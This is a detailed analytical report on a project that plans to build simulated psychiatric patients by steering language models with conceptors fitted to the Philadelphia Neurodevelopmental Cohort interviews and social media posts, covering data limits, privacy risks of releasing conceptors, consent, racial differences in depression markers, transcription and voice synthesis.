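The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (PNC) grew out of a genetics project for which the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia recruited 50,293 young people through its non-psychiatric clinics between 2006 and 2012. According to *Genetic risk and transdiagnostic traits in anorexia nervosa, obsessive-compulsive disorder, and schizophrenia*, 19,161 of them were eligible for the PNC. They were 8 to 21 years old, spoke English well, had agreed in writing to further contact, and had no significant developmental delay or physical condition that would interfere with testing. Researchers from the hospital and Penn selected people at random within groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity, and 9,428 completed the clinical and cognitive assessments. *Neurogenetic mechanisms of risk for ADHD* dates this second stage to November 2009 to December 2011.

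Wellcome puts the cohort at "9,500+" and NYU at "~10,000", probably rounding the same number. *Executive function as a generalized determinant of psychopathology and functional outcome* gives the total as 9,498, and other papers report slightly fewer, depending on how many participants had complete data.

The cohort was 56% white, 33% African American and 11% from other groups. Some participants had come to the hospital for a routine check-up and others with a life-threatening illness, according to NITRC's *Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (PNC)*. *Association between polygenic risk for schizophrenia, neurocognition and social cognition across development* notes that the researchers did not exclude people with psychiatric illness but also did not recruit at psychiatric clinics. The cohort's rate of mental illness should therefore be about the same as among the hospital's other young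 patients, and far lower than among patients at a psychiatric service.

### What the interviewers asked

Participants' symptoms come from GOASSESS, a computerised interview. The University of Pennsylvania describes it as a shortened version of the Kiddie-SADS, a standard diagnostic interview for children and teenagers. According to the European Genome-phenome Archive's *Neurodevelopmental Genomics*, the interview's topics include depression, mania, phobias and other anxiety disorders, attention and conduct problems, psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Interviewers also took a timeline of life events and asked about mental illness in the participant's close relatives.

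The interviewers had bachelor's or master's degrees and 25 hours of training. *Genetic influences on externalizing psychopathology overlap with cognitive functioning* reports that a certified observer watched each of them work, rated them on a 60-item checklist and compared their coding of the answers with the observer's own. They had to repeat the assessment until they passed.

The interviewers questioned only a parent or guardian for participants aged 8 to 10, both the participant and a parent for ages 11 to 17, and only the participant for ages 18 to 21. The interviews for the youngest group therefore contain only an adult's description of the child, which is poor material for a simulated patient who speaks in the first person.

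Most researchers use the coded answers, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For example, *Shared genetic etiology between obsessive-compulsive disorder, obsessive-compulsive symptoms in the population* adds up 22 such answers to get a score for obsessions and compulsions. Participants who said "no" to every symptom could leave the questions about the symptoms' consequences blank. If the rest of the interview worked this way, healthy participants said little except "no", while those with symptoms had more to explain.

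STELLAR needs the speech behind these codes. NYU refers to "recorded clinical interviews", but the archive's description of the study lists no audio or transcripts. Neither NYU nor Scheffler gives the number or length of the recordings. The number of usable interviews could be much smaller than 9,498. *Textual forma mentis networks bridge language structure, emotional content and psychopathology levels* (2025) used interviews from a different study of young people and found usable transcripts for 232 of 664 participants.

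### From yes-or-no answers to symptom dimensions

Someone who worries a lot is also more likely to feel low, so researchers often replace a long list of answers with scores on a few symptom dimensions. *Genetic influences on externalizing psychopathology* did this for 9,421 members of the cohort, using 112 GOASSESS questions and a bifactor model. In this model, each answer depends on a general level of distress and on one specific dimension:

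y = λ_g G + λ_s S + e

G is the person's general distress, and S is their level on the specific dimension. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loadings λ_g and λ_s set how strongly the question reflects each, and e covers everything else. The person answers "yes" if y exceeds a threshold τ, which is higher for rarer symptoms.

An invented question about feeling sad most of the day might have λ_g = 0.6, λ_s = 0.5 and τ = 1. If y also has a standard deviation of 1, then e has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.62. For a person with G = 1 and S = 0, y averages 0.6, so they answer "yes" only if e is above 0.4. This happens 26% of the time if e is normally distributed.

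| Person | General distress (G) | Anxious-misery (S) | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| High general distress only | 1 | 0 | 26% |
| High anxious-misery only | 0 | 1 | 21% |
| High on both | 1 | 1 | 56% |

A single "yes" to a question about sadness could reflect general distress or anxious-misery, so researchers have to look at the other 111 answers. The model attributes more of the sadness to general distress if the person also reports phobias, fights and hearing voices, and more to anxious-misery if they report only low mood and worry.

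The model also treats all the dimensions as uncorrelated. *Disentangling shared and unique effects of parenting on psychopathology*, which applies a bifactor model to different data, explains that the specific dimensions then measure a narrower style of problem, after accounting for general psychopathology. A high anxious-misery score means more sadness and worry than the person's overall distress would predict, so someone who is extremely unwell in every way could have an average score.

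This could be a problem for STELLAR, because Wellcome's grant summary lists the four specific dimensions but omits the general one. NYU gives a third version of the list.

| Dimension in the model | Symptoms | Wellcome's summary | NYU's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious-misery | Mood and anxiety | Anxious/misery | Anxiety and depression, listed separately |
| Fear | Phobias | Fear | Fear |
| Psychosis-spectrum | Hallucinations, suspicion and related symptoms | Psychosis | Psychosis |
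| Externalizing | Attention and conduct problems | Behavioral/externalizing | Not listed |
| General | All of the above | Not listed | Not listed |

NYU's version is closer to what trainers would ask for, and to Wellcome's programme, which covers anxiety, depression and psychosis. But an anxious-misery score cannot separate anxiety from depression, so the team would have to go back to individual answers or diagnoses. Leaving out externalizing also means trainees get less practice with restless or hostile patients, who are hard to interview.

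The team could choose a model without a general dimension, in which the specific dimensions can correlate. People with severe illness would then tend to score highly on several of them. *Transdiagnostic dimensions of psychopathology explain individuals’ unique deviations from normative neurodevelopment* uses another option, an extended model built on the same interview. Neither Wellcome nor NYU says which model STELLAR will use, although Wellcome's four names match the bifactor model's specific dimensions almost exactly.

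### From a recorded answer to a conceptor

Suppose an interviewer asks a 16-year-old whether there has been a time when nothing was fun, and the teenager answers, "Yeah, last winter. I quit band and I didn't even care." This invented reply would probably go through five steps before it affected a simulated patient.

| Step | What the team would do | Described or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Write out the recording | Described by NYU and Scheffler |
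| Symptom label | Mark the reply, or the whole interview, as showing loss of interest | NYU and Wellcome mention labels and annotation; how much text each label covers is inferred |
| Contrasting sets | Put it with similar replies, and collect others from people without the symptom | Inferred from the team's papers |
| Activations | Run each reply through a language model and average its activations at one layer | Described for composed sentences, inferred for interviews |
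| Matrix | Combine the activations into R and calculate the conceptor C | Wellcome says conceptors will come from the cohort; the formula is in the team's papers |

If the team labels whole interviews with a symptom score, everything a depressed teenager says, including remarks about school and pets, counts as depressed language. That might capture real differences in how depressed people talk, but it would also include much that has nothing to do with depression. Labelling single replies would exclude more of this unrelated material but take far more work.

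Short answers are another problem, because if a participant just says "yes", only the interviewer's question describes the symptom. The team could include the question, but then every passage in both sets would contain the wording of GOASSESS. A conceptor fitted to both sets might mostly capture the language of psychiatric interviews. In November, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked for a similar problem by comparing conceptors for sentiment and political leaning with ones fitted to neutral sentences on the same topics. The sentiment and political conceptors captured more of the intended contrast in all 40 comparisons. The team would need to repeat this check on interviews, perhaps with neutral stretches of the same recordings.

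The interviews also contain the wrong kind of contrast for the team's preferred method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish a sentence that denies a symptom ("My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal") from one that expresses its opposite ("My usual hobbies fill me with excitement and delight"). GOASSESS mostly produces denials because it asks about problems. When the group fitted conceptors to a concept and its absence, steering strengthened the intended end of the contrast about 60% as much, on average, as when they fitted them to two opposites. They measured this with a classifier applied to the model's activations, so the effect on what a simulated patient says could differ.

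Conceptors may not be the best use of the interviews. In the same paper, the group had GPT-6-Luna compare steered and ordinary replies from five small models. Replies steered with a conceptor expressed depression more strongly in 48% of comparisons, counting ties as failures. The figure was 91% when the prompt instead included eight examples, and also when it simply asked for a stronger expression. The test measured strength of expression, and prompted patients already express symptoms strongly enough. Still, the team should compare its conceptors with a prompt that contains a few well-chosen interview replies.

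### Do these interviews suit the purpose?

The participants were young and mostly well, which is a limitation because many trainees will treat adults who are very ill. A depressed teenager might talk about school and parents, while an older patient might talk about a divorce or a failing business. A persona in the prompt could replace these biographical details, but whether it could replace a teenager's way of speaking is less clear. The recordings are also in English, from one American region, and at least 15 years old.

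*Genetic and clinical analyses of psychosis spectrum symptoms* defines the cohort's psychosis spectrum by symptoms at any time in a person's life, judged against what is normal for their age. A 15-year-old who once heard a voice call their name might be included, depending on the details. A conceptor fitted to such people could help simulate early or mild psychosis, which trainees should learn to recognise. I don't expect it to simulate someone in an acute episode, whose speech may be hard to follow.

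The shortage of severe cases matters more if the team needs many of them. If one person in 100 had a severe form of some condition, the cohort would contain about 95 such people, close to the number of sentences (100) the group used for each end of a concept. Severe combinations are much rarer. If two dimensions are independent, only 0.25% of people are in the top 5% on both, or about 24 people in the cohort. With three independent dimensions, the expected number is about one. Some of these people would be under 11, so their interviews would be with a parent.

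Yes-or-no questions also make it hard to learn how intense a symptom is. The dimension scores depend on which symptoms a person reported, so a high score mostly means more symptoms, not necessarily worse ones. To learn how one symptom sounds at different strengths, the team would want a severity rating for each symptom and speech from the same day.

Such data exist elsewhere. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) used interviews from AMP-SCZ, an international study of people at risk of schizophrenia. It matched transcripts of 308 open conversations and 433 clinical interviews with scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, on which a clinician rates the severity of each symptom. *Natural language processing methods are sensitive to sub-clinical linguistic differences* used recordings made at Penn of outpatients who already had schizophrenia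 or schizoaffective disorder, talking freely for roughly 11 to 16 minutes. Sunghye Cho, one of STELLAR's grantholders, co-wrote the paper. These patients were stable, so their recordings would not capture an acute episode either, but the patients are closer to one than most of the cohort.

The PNC does have strengths for this work. Its interviewers asked everyone the same questions, so differences between participants' answers are easier to interpret than they would be in unstructured conversations. Its community sample also includes people with two or three troubling symptoms and no diagnosis. Clinics tend to miss these people, and prompted models rarely imitate them. Young people's speech can also carry clinical information. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Analyze Children’s Speech to Predict Future Mental Health* reports on a study of more than 200 children aged 9 to 13, in which programs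 predicted disorders six years ahead better than panels of experts did. The useful signals included pronouns and conjunctions. However, those children were talking at length about stressful events, which gives a program much more to analyze than "yes" and "no".

The cohort's coded answers may be more useful than its recordings. Prompted patients in *The Average Patient* varied most when the model was given a real person's symptoms, and GOASSESS provides symptom patterns for more than 9,000 people. The team could put these patterns into prompts without transcribing anything, although they would not show the model how these people talk.

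Age is the easiest gap to narrow. The participants are now between about 23 and their late thirties, and *Environmental adversity is associated with attenuated positive symptoms and complex cognition* (Ered, Dietterich and colleagues, 2025) reports on Penn's long-term follow-up of some of them. If the follow-up included recorded interviews, they would be an obvious addition, but neither Wellcome nor NYU mentions using them.

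### What a published conceptor gives away

NYU plans to release its conceptors under open-source licences. The algebra gives reason for caution, because a conceptor might reveal something about the people whose interviews were used to make it, even though it contains no sentences.

The formula for a conceptor with aperture α also works in reverse, to recover R, the table of activation strengths:

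C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides on the right by R + α⁻²I gives

CR + α⁻²C = R

Moving CR to the other side gives α⁻²C = (I − C)R, and therefore

R = α⁻²(I − C)⁻¹C = α⁻²C(I − C)⁻¹

The order of the last two matrices doesn't matter because they have the same eigenvectors. The inverse always exists because every gate of a conceptor is below 1. With α = 1, for example, a gate of 0.8 gives back a strength of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a gate of 0.2 gives back 0.25.

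Anyone with C and α can therefore calculate R. Keeping α secret would hardly help to hide R, because C(I − C)⁻¹ equals α²R, which is R multiplied by a single unknown number. Rounding the published figures would make the recovered R somewhat less accurate, mostly in its strongest directions. Changing a gate from 0.800 to 0.801 moves the recovered strength only from 4.00 to 4.03, but a change from 0.998 to 0.999 moves it from 499 to 999.

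R is still an average, so different sets of activations can have the same R. For example, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same R as (√2, √2) and (√2, −√2). So nobody can simply read the individual activations off a conceptor.

A leak of individual activations would be serious. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different texts almost always produce different activations, and presents a method that recovers the exact text from them. It argues that organisations should protect stored activations as carefully as the text itself. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested such attacks on sensitive texts, including medical dialogues. Some of these attacks need the model's weights, as does the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). This requirement would offer little protection here, because anyone using a STELLAR conceptor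 needs a copy of the same model.

These attacks start from the activations of particular texts, which R mixes together. But R, and so C, can still be enough to check a guess about what was in the training set. Suppose activations have three numbers and the training set has two passages, at (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In both, the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the same is true of any mixture of the two. The conceptor has a gate of zero in the one direction that breaks this rule. An outsider can run a guessed sentence through the model and check whether its activation fits the rule. If the activation is (1, 1, 1), it doesn't fit, so the sentence was not in the training set. If it fits, the sentence probably was, because a real activation has thousands of numbers and would almost never fit by accident.

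This works whenever there are fewer passages than numbers in an activation, as with the group's 200 sentences and 2,304 numbers. An outsider who already knew what someone had said could confirm that the sentence was in the data. An outsider might even be able to reconstruct unknown sentences if the team fitted a conceptor to the activations at every token and there were few enough tokens. They could try every possible first word, keep the ones that fit, and then try every second word. The group usually averages over each whole passage, which prevents this word-by-word search. Both attacks are possibilities that follow from the algebra, but I know of no test of either on a conceptor.

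Using many more passages is a good defence. Once they outnumber the dimensions, almost any sentence fits and the exact check stops working. The team could also add random noise to R before calculating C. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* found that noise protected individual activations poorly, since attackers could still recover similar text even when the noise badly damaged the model's output. But an average over thousands of passages needs much less noise to hide any one of them. Neither defence works well for rare combinations of symptoms, because a conceptor based on 24 people exposes each of them far more than one based on 5,000.

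### What participants agreed to

Participants first gave written consent to genetic research and to further contact from researchers. They then consented to the PNC itself, with a parent's permission if they were under 18. Ethics boards at Penn and the hospital approved the study. Nobody in 2010 could have had in mind a language model that imitates patients, so an ethics board would have to decide whether the consent forms were broad enough to cover one. The answer may differ for audio, transcripts and coded answers.

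There is a precedent for reusing interviews without asking participants again. Columbia University decided that the study of AMP-SCZ transcripts did not count as research on human subjects, because it analysed existing data with all identifying details removed. But that study obtained the transcripts with permission from a controlled archive and used them to measure symptoms, whereas STELLAR would use the interviews to build patient simulations and give them to anyone who wants them. Removing names also protects people less when they describe unusual lives, and GOASSESS asks about their relatives' mental illness.

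Open release would also place fewer restrictions on the conceptor than now apply to the cohort's data. Researchers need authorisation to use the data, which are available through dbGaP, a US government database, although *The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort* (2016) describes them as publicly available. Anyone could use a conceptor released under an open-source licence without authorisation, and the team could not take it back if someone found a way to extract text from it.

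The team has already been more careful than NYU's promise suggests. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues plan to restrict access to their depression sentences because some refer to suicidal thoughts, even though the sentences describe no real person. In their May paper, they also recommend rate limits, human review and clear disclosure for any conceptors they release. The team can enforce a rate limit on a service it runs, but not on a file someone has downloaded.

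Clinicians could instead study the interviews and write new sentences in the same manner, and the team could publish only conceptors fitted to those sentences. This would make it much harder to trace anything to a participant, as long as the clinicians did not copy memorable phrases. But it would also lose some of the interviews' value. Neville Ryant of the Linguistic Data Consortium told Scheffler that the simulations must be grounded in real clinical speech to be useful for training.

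The other way is to ask the participants, who gave permission for researchers to contact them again and are all now adults who can decide for themselves. Many will have moved or will not reply, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. But STELLAR doesn't need all 9,498 participants. A few hundred who knew how their interviews would be used would be enough to fit the first conceptors, and some might be willing to record a new interview as adults.

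## Social media posts, transcripts, voices and the avatar

The STELLAR team also plans to use social media posts, in which people may describe their distress at length and without prompting, instead of answering "yes" or "no". Guntuku, who leads this part of the project, told Scheffler that many symptoms appear in everyday talk as well as in clinics. But few posts include a diagnosis, so the team has to decide which users to count as depressed.

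### What makes a post "depressed"

The results of two tests in the team's May paper depended heavily on that decision. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran two sets of Reddit posts through three small language models and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell depressed posts from others. The classifiers were nearly perfect on one set and not much better than guessing on the other.

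The group measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen depressed post higher than a randomly chosen other post. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For example, if two depressed posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other posts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the depressed post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

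| | Forum labels | User labels |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as depressed | A post from a depression forum | Any post by someone who posts in mental health forums |
| Number of posts | About 200,000 | About 216,000 |
| AUC | 0.96–0.99 | 0.60–0.64 |

Labelling people by the forum they post in makes the task easy because people in a depression forum write about depression. A classifier can succeed by spotting words such as "antidepressant", without detecting anything about the writer's state of mind. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also attribute the high scores to topic and vocabulary. This labelling method counts a man as depressed if he asks the forum how to help his depressed wife, and it misses a depressed man who complains about his job in another forum.

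User labels have the opposite fault, because they count some posts about ants or rappers as depressed if the writer also posted in a mental health forum. The posts come from *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media* (Rai, Shelat and colleagues, 2024), which compared Reddit users in India with users elsewhere, mostly in Western countries. Of the people first found in mental health forums, only 36.1% belonged to the main depression forum. The conceptor paper calls this set "Clinical Depression", but it contains no clinical diagnoses.

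The user-labelled test was also stricter because each writer's posts were all in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a writer's style. The conceptor paper describes no such precaution for the forum posts.

Neither result shows how well these models represent depression itself. A conceptor fitted to forum posts would probably make the simulated patient talk more about depression, discussing a diagnosis and medication fluently. Real patients often come in complaining of tiredness or backache, and the trainee has to work out that they are depressed. The team would capture the illness better by comparing posts on the same topic from people with high and low scores on a depression questionnaire.

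### Markers that depend on race

Guntuku has already worked with data of roughly this kind. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores of 868 American adults, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. About three quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, in the mild range. Both groups had written a lot, with medians of about 14,300 words for White participants and 12,600 for Black participants.

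Psychologists have long linked depression to words such as "I", "me" and "my". *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which draws on 21 reviews of mood disorders, describes this link as the most consistent finding about language. In the Facebook study, White participants with worse depression used these words more. Black participants used them more than White participants overall, but at about the same rate however depressed they were. Five negative topics, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were also linked to depression only in White participants.

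The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores, and tested both models on people whose posts they had not used in training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
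| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 accounts for less than 2%. Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression in the same way across racial groups, so the questionnaire is unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the model trained on Black participants' posts should not have done better on White participants, since models usually work best on the kind of data they learned from. Chance could explain this result, because with 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.20 and 0.13 is only about 1.2 standard errors, whereas the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is about four. Wang also objects, more convincingly, that the researchers tried BERT without training it further on the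 task, and that a stronger model might have found signs theirs missed.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that the setting may explain the lack of linguistic markers instead. Facebook is public, and people who already face racism may be especially reluctant to reveal a mental illness there. On this view, the markers could still appear in therapy or private messages. Rai and colleagues mention that tone of voice or speaking rate might show signs of depression.

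Later studies of speech have not settled the question. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used interview transcripts rather than public posts. GPT-4o-mini detected depression better than an older kind of model, but racial gaps remained even with different instructions or more examples. Only nine African American and three Hispanic participants in the data had depression, so a single person could change the results substantially. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern for loneliness. Lonelier White participants used more words about themselves and more negative words, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.19, but no word category was significantly linked to high loneliness in Black participants.

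Culture and language change the markers too. In the Reddit comparison, the link between "I" words and posting about mental health was three times as strong among Western users as among Indian users. Indian users more often asked for advice and wrote about exams. They mentioned bodily complaints less than Western users, although Indian patients commonly report them in clinics. Posts can therefore also misrepresent the people a clinician will meet. Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun "I", and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between "I" words and severity in Korean patients with bipolar disorder.

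If the team fits a depression conceptor mostly to White Americans' posts and applies it to a simulated Black patient, increasing the depression might add self-criticism and more uses of "I". Neither was associated with depression among the Black participants on Facebook. Trainees could learn to listen for these signs and miss depression in people who don't show them. About a third of the PNC is African American, so the team could use the PNC interviews to check which markers also indicate depression in private conversation before relying on posts.

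### Who spoke when

Before using the interviews, the team must separate the participant's voice from the interviewer's, a task called diarization. Otherwise it would fit its conceptors partly to the interviewer's questions. A typical diarization program finds the stretches of speech, cuts them into short segments, turns each segment into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and groups similar lists. Another program, or a person, then decides which group belongs to the participant.

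The usual measure of mistakes is the diarization error rate (DER). *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026), which tests programs on clinical interviews, gives the standard formula:

DER = (missed speech + speech given to the wrong person + non-speech marked as speech) / total speech

All of these are lengths of time. In an interview with 100 seconds of speech, 80 from the interviewer and 20 from a teenager, the program might miss 4 seconds of the teenager's answers, attribute another 5 to the interviewer, and mark 3 seconds of a scraping chair as speech. The DER would be (4 + 5 + 3)/100, or 12%, which is a good score. But the program would have lost 9 of the teenager's 20 seconds, nearly half of the speech STELLAR needs. The team should therefore measure errors in participants' speech separately, as *DiaWhisper-DPO* does for the speaking turns of doctors and patients.

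A 12% error rate is about the best that programs achieve on general recordings. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested five programs on 196.6 hours of speech in five languages for *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025). The best had a diarization error rate of 11.2%, and the best open-source one 13.3%. Missed speech was the main cause of error, so in an interview full of short answers, a program could easily miss a soft "no".

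Neville Ryant, a member of STELLAR's team, helped build the DIHARD challenges, competitions for diarizing difficult recordings, and was first author of the papers on the second and third. *The Second DIHARD Diarization Challenge* (2019) reports that in the first challenge, in 2018, even the best programs had error rates above 75% on some kinds of recording when they had to find the speech themselves. By the third, the median error rate across all recordings had fallen from 40% to under 25%, according to *The Third DIHARD Diarization Challenge* (2020). The third challenge included clinical interviews with children, on which programs generally had error rates between 15% and 25%, or between 10% and 20% when the organisers told them where the speech was.

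Programs still do much worse with very young children. In *Automated Pronunciation Evaluation for Korean Toddler Speech* (2026), the best of three programs had a DER of 33%, and the other two scored 136% and 154%. Scores can exceed 100% because a program can mark any amount of noise as speech. The children were two to five years old, so the figures are a poor guide to teenagers, but they show that a program that works well with adults may not work well with younger speakers.

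Psychiatric interviews bring their own difficulties, many of them things a good interviewer does on purpose. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026) lists emotional speech, small responses such as "mm-hm", and the tendency of two people in conversation to mirror each other's feelings.

### From sound to text

The next step is speech recognition. Its standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a teenager says, "Yeah, um, last winter. I, I quit band," and the program writes, "Yeah, last winter. I quit band," the transcript keeps the meaning but loses the hesitation. The program has dropped two of eight words, an error rate of 25%.

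Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser that NYU names in a job advertisement for STELLAR, tends to make this kind of mistake. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that three versions of Whisper had word error rates of 8.6 to 10.1% on older people's unscripted speech. Nearly half of the errors were missing words, disproportionately hesitations and stumbles. These omissions are acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which symptoms someone reported, but they are a problem for STELLAR because it also wants its simulated patients to talk like real ones.

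Poor recordings add to transcription errors. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used WhisperX, a program built on Whisper, to transcribe 1,108 visits to primary care doctors. The word error rate was 45.2% in the 92 transcripts checked against manual ones. The researchers think the true rate was lower, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about other sounds. Still, recordings as old as the PNC's could lead to similar errors.

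The Linguistic Data Consortium plans to adapt speech recognition tools to clinical interviews and to produce manual transcripts and annotations. People could transcribe a sample in full, including every "um", repeated word and long pause, and use it to retrain the recogniser and measure its remaining errors. Sunghye Cho's checks on the automatic transcripts would need to compare error rates by age, accent and severity of illness. If the recogniser makes more mistakes with disorganised speech, a conceptor for psychosis could reproduce transcription errors. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found WhisperX accurate enough for measuring incoherence, but recommends further training on more disorganised speech.

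### What a voice carries

Clinicians listen to how patients talk as well as to what they say, and a good transcript would preserve some of the useful features. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* found that depressed speakers in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia used fewer words, fewer long words and more negative language than healthy speakers. Coherence also depends mostly on the words, and a program can estimate it by turning successive phrases into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. A patient who starts an answer by talking about breakfast and ends it by talking about the colour of a neighbour's car would score low.

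Other features are present only in the audio. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites research linking more severe depression to slower speech in English, Spanish and Dutch. It warns that measures of pitch variation may fail in languages such as Mandarin, where pitch changes the meaning of a word. *Reading Between the Lines* combines the timing of pauses with coherence to estimate how disorganised a speaker's thinking is.

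NYU lists three papers by team members on speech in depression or schizophrenia among the project's foundations. One used a verbal fluency task, in which people name as many words of a given kind as they can within a time limit. People may pause in that task to search for the next word, so their pauses might not match those of someone answering a question about suicide.

Steering a text-generating model can change the words of an answer, and so its length and coherence, but it cannot set the speed, pauses or pitch of the voice. The same 60-word reply takes 24 seconds at 150 words a minute and 36 seconds at 100. If a synthetic voice reads a bleak reply quickly and cheerfully, the trainee may reasonably conclude that the patient is hiding something or isn't very depressed.

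The voice would therefore need its own controls, matched to the symptoms in the text. A trainer who asks for severe depression should get slower speech as well as darker words, but not always to the same degree, since real patients differ. The team must also control how long the program takes to reply. A trainee could mistake a three-second processing delay for the slowness of depression, and instant replies would hide that slowness in a patient who should have it.

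To address this, NYU aims to develop "multimodal" conceptors that combine words and sound. Cho leads the work, and NYU has not published a method. The same job advertisement mentions wav2vec, a model that turns recorded speech into activations. The team could fit a conceptor to those activations, but wav2vec analyses speech and doesn't produce it, so the conceptor could not change a patient's voice by itself. To change the voice, the team would have to steer a model that generates speech, or use the measurements to adjust the settings of a separate synthetic voice. The Linguistic Data Consortium will assess how natural the voices sound and how well they match the intended speech patterns. A voice could easily sound natural and still not match those patterns, because a pleasant, fluent voice is wrong for many patients.

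Copying the participants' own voices would be a mistake, because a relative might recognise a voice much more easily than a transcript with the names removed.

### Simulated patients that already speak

The closest published comparison is *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026), which describes a training system from two Italian universities. Language models played the patient, the trainee therapist and the supervisor in 2,100 first interviews in Italian, and no human trainees took part. The patients had depression, generalised anxiety or borderline personality disorder, and their prompts came from published clinical cases. Each prompt covered tone, pace and favourite phrases as well as symptoms. A patient could become defensive or leave if the therapist was dismissive.

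The system produced speech in two ways. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes in speech and produces speech directly, so hesitation and tone can pass between the two speakers. Two smaller Google models from the Gemma 4 family also take in speech but reply in text, which a separate program reads aloud. The researchers also ran the Gemma models in text alone, so the effect of adding a voice can be seen.

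Adding speech made fairly little difference to the Gemma trainees' scores. The supervisor model rated each simulated trainee's skill from 0 to 66, a scale on which real therapists in an earlier study averaged 31.0. One Gemma model averaged 50.7 in text and 48.2 with speech, and the other averaged 56.0 and 52.7. The Gemini trainees averaged 30.0, close to the human therapists. Rizzi and colleagues suggest that direct speech reveals limitations that fluent text hides, but they accept that their design can't separate this from other differences between the models. The Gemini trainees also had a different supervisor from the Gemma trainees, which alone could have changed the scores.

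These ratings concern the therapist. To check the patients, the researchers mainly counted emotional words in transcripts. Depressed patients used significantly more sad words than chance in all seven versions of the system, and anxious patients used more fearful words in five. This is a reasonable check on what the patients said, but it could not detect a depressed patient whose voice sounded cheerful.

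The comparison also shows that STELLAR will have to choose what kind of model to use. Gemini handles speech directly, but outside researchers cannot steer it with conceptors because Google does not release its weights. They can steer the Gemma models, but those need a separate voice system. To control words and sound together, the team would need an open model that generates speech itself, and would have to test whether conceptors work on it.

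### The avatar and its feedback

NYU is advertising for an engineer to give STELLAR's simulated patients a face by connecting the steered language models to an avatar from SoulMachines, a company that makes animated digital people. The engineer would also build tools to record sessions and give trainees automatic feedback.

Psychiatrists routinely note a patient's eye contact, expression and movement. An avatar lets trainees practice this, which a text conversation can't. But the avatar's expressions can also contradict its words or voice. Companies usually design avatars to seem attentive and friendly, and a patient with severe depression or suspicious thoughts may be neither. The team would have to match the avatar's expressions, as well as its voice, to each patient's symptoms. Neither NYU nor Scheffler describes how the team will do this.

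Using a commercial avatar also limits what the team can share, because another institution would need the company's agreement to use the same one. If the company changed its terms or closed, the team would have to rebuild the avatar. A design that also works with voice alone would reduce this risk and cost less for the places where trainees have the least access to supervision.

MyMentorLLM shows a risk of automatic feedback. Its simulated trainees chose a diagnosis, received comments from an automatic supervisor and could then change the diagnosis. The feedback raised the share of correct diagnoses for borderline personality disorder from 65.3% to 82.6%, but lowered it for depression from 91.0% to 82.6%, mostly because trainees switched to anxiety. The smallest model abandoned correct diagnoses most often, giving up 12 to 16% of them, while most of the larger models almost never did. Human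 trainees may be harder to sway than a small language model, although nervous beginners might not be. Rizzi and colleagues recommend that an automatic supervisor cite evidence from the transcript and let trainees keep a diagnosis they can justify.

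## How to judge whether a simulated patient is faithful

At the funded teams' opening meeting in July 2026, STELLAR's team asked for shared standards on when a simulated patient is "faithful enough to trust", according to Neuromatch. This is hard to settle partly because "faithful" covers at least four questions, and a simulated patient can fail one while doing well on the others.

| Question | Example of a failure | Likely to check it at STELLAR |
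|---|---|---|
| Is one conversation plausible? | A severely depressed patient makes long, polished speeches | Ryant, who leads the human ratings |
| Does the patient show the intended symptoms at the intended severity? | A trainer asks for mild depression and gets severe | Moore, with the clinicians |
| Do many patients differ as real ones do? | Ten patients with moderate depression all have the same symptoms | Moore |
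| Is the portrayal respectful? | Every Black patient turns out to use drugs | Calkins and Gordon |

The last column is an inference from the roles on New York University's website, which does not assign people to these questions.

### Rating a single conversation

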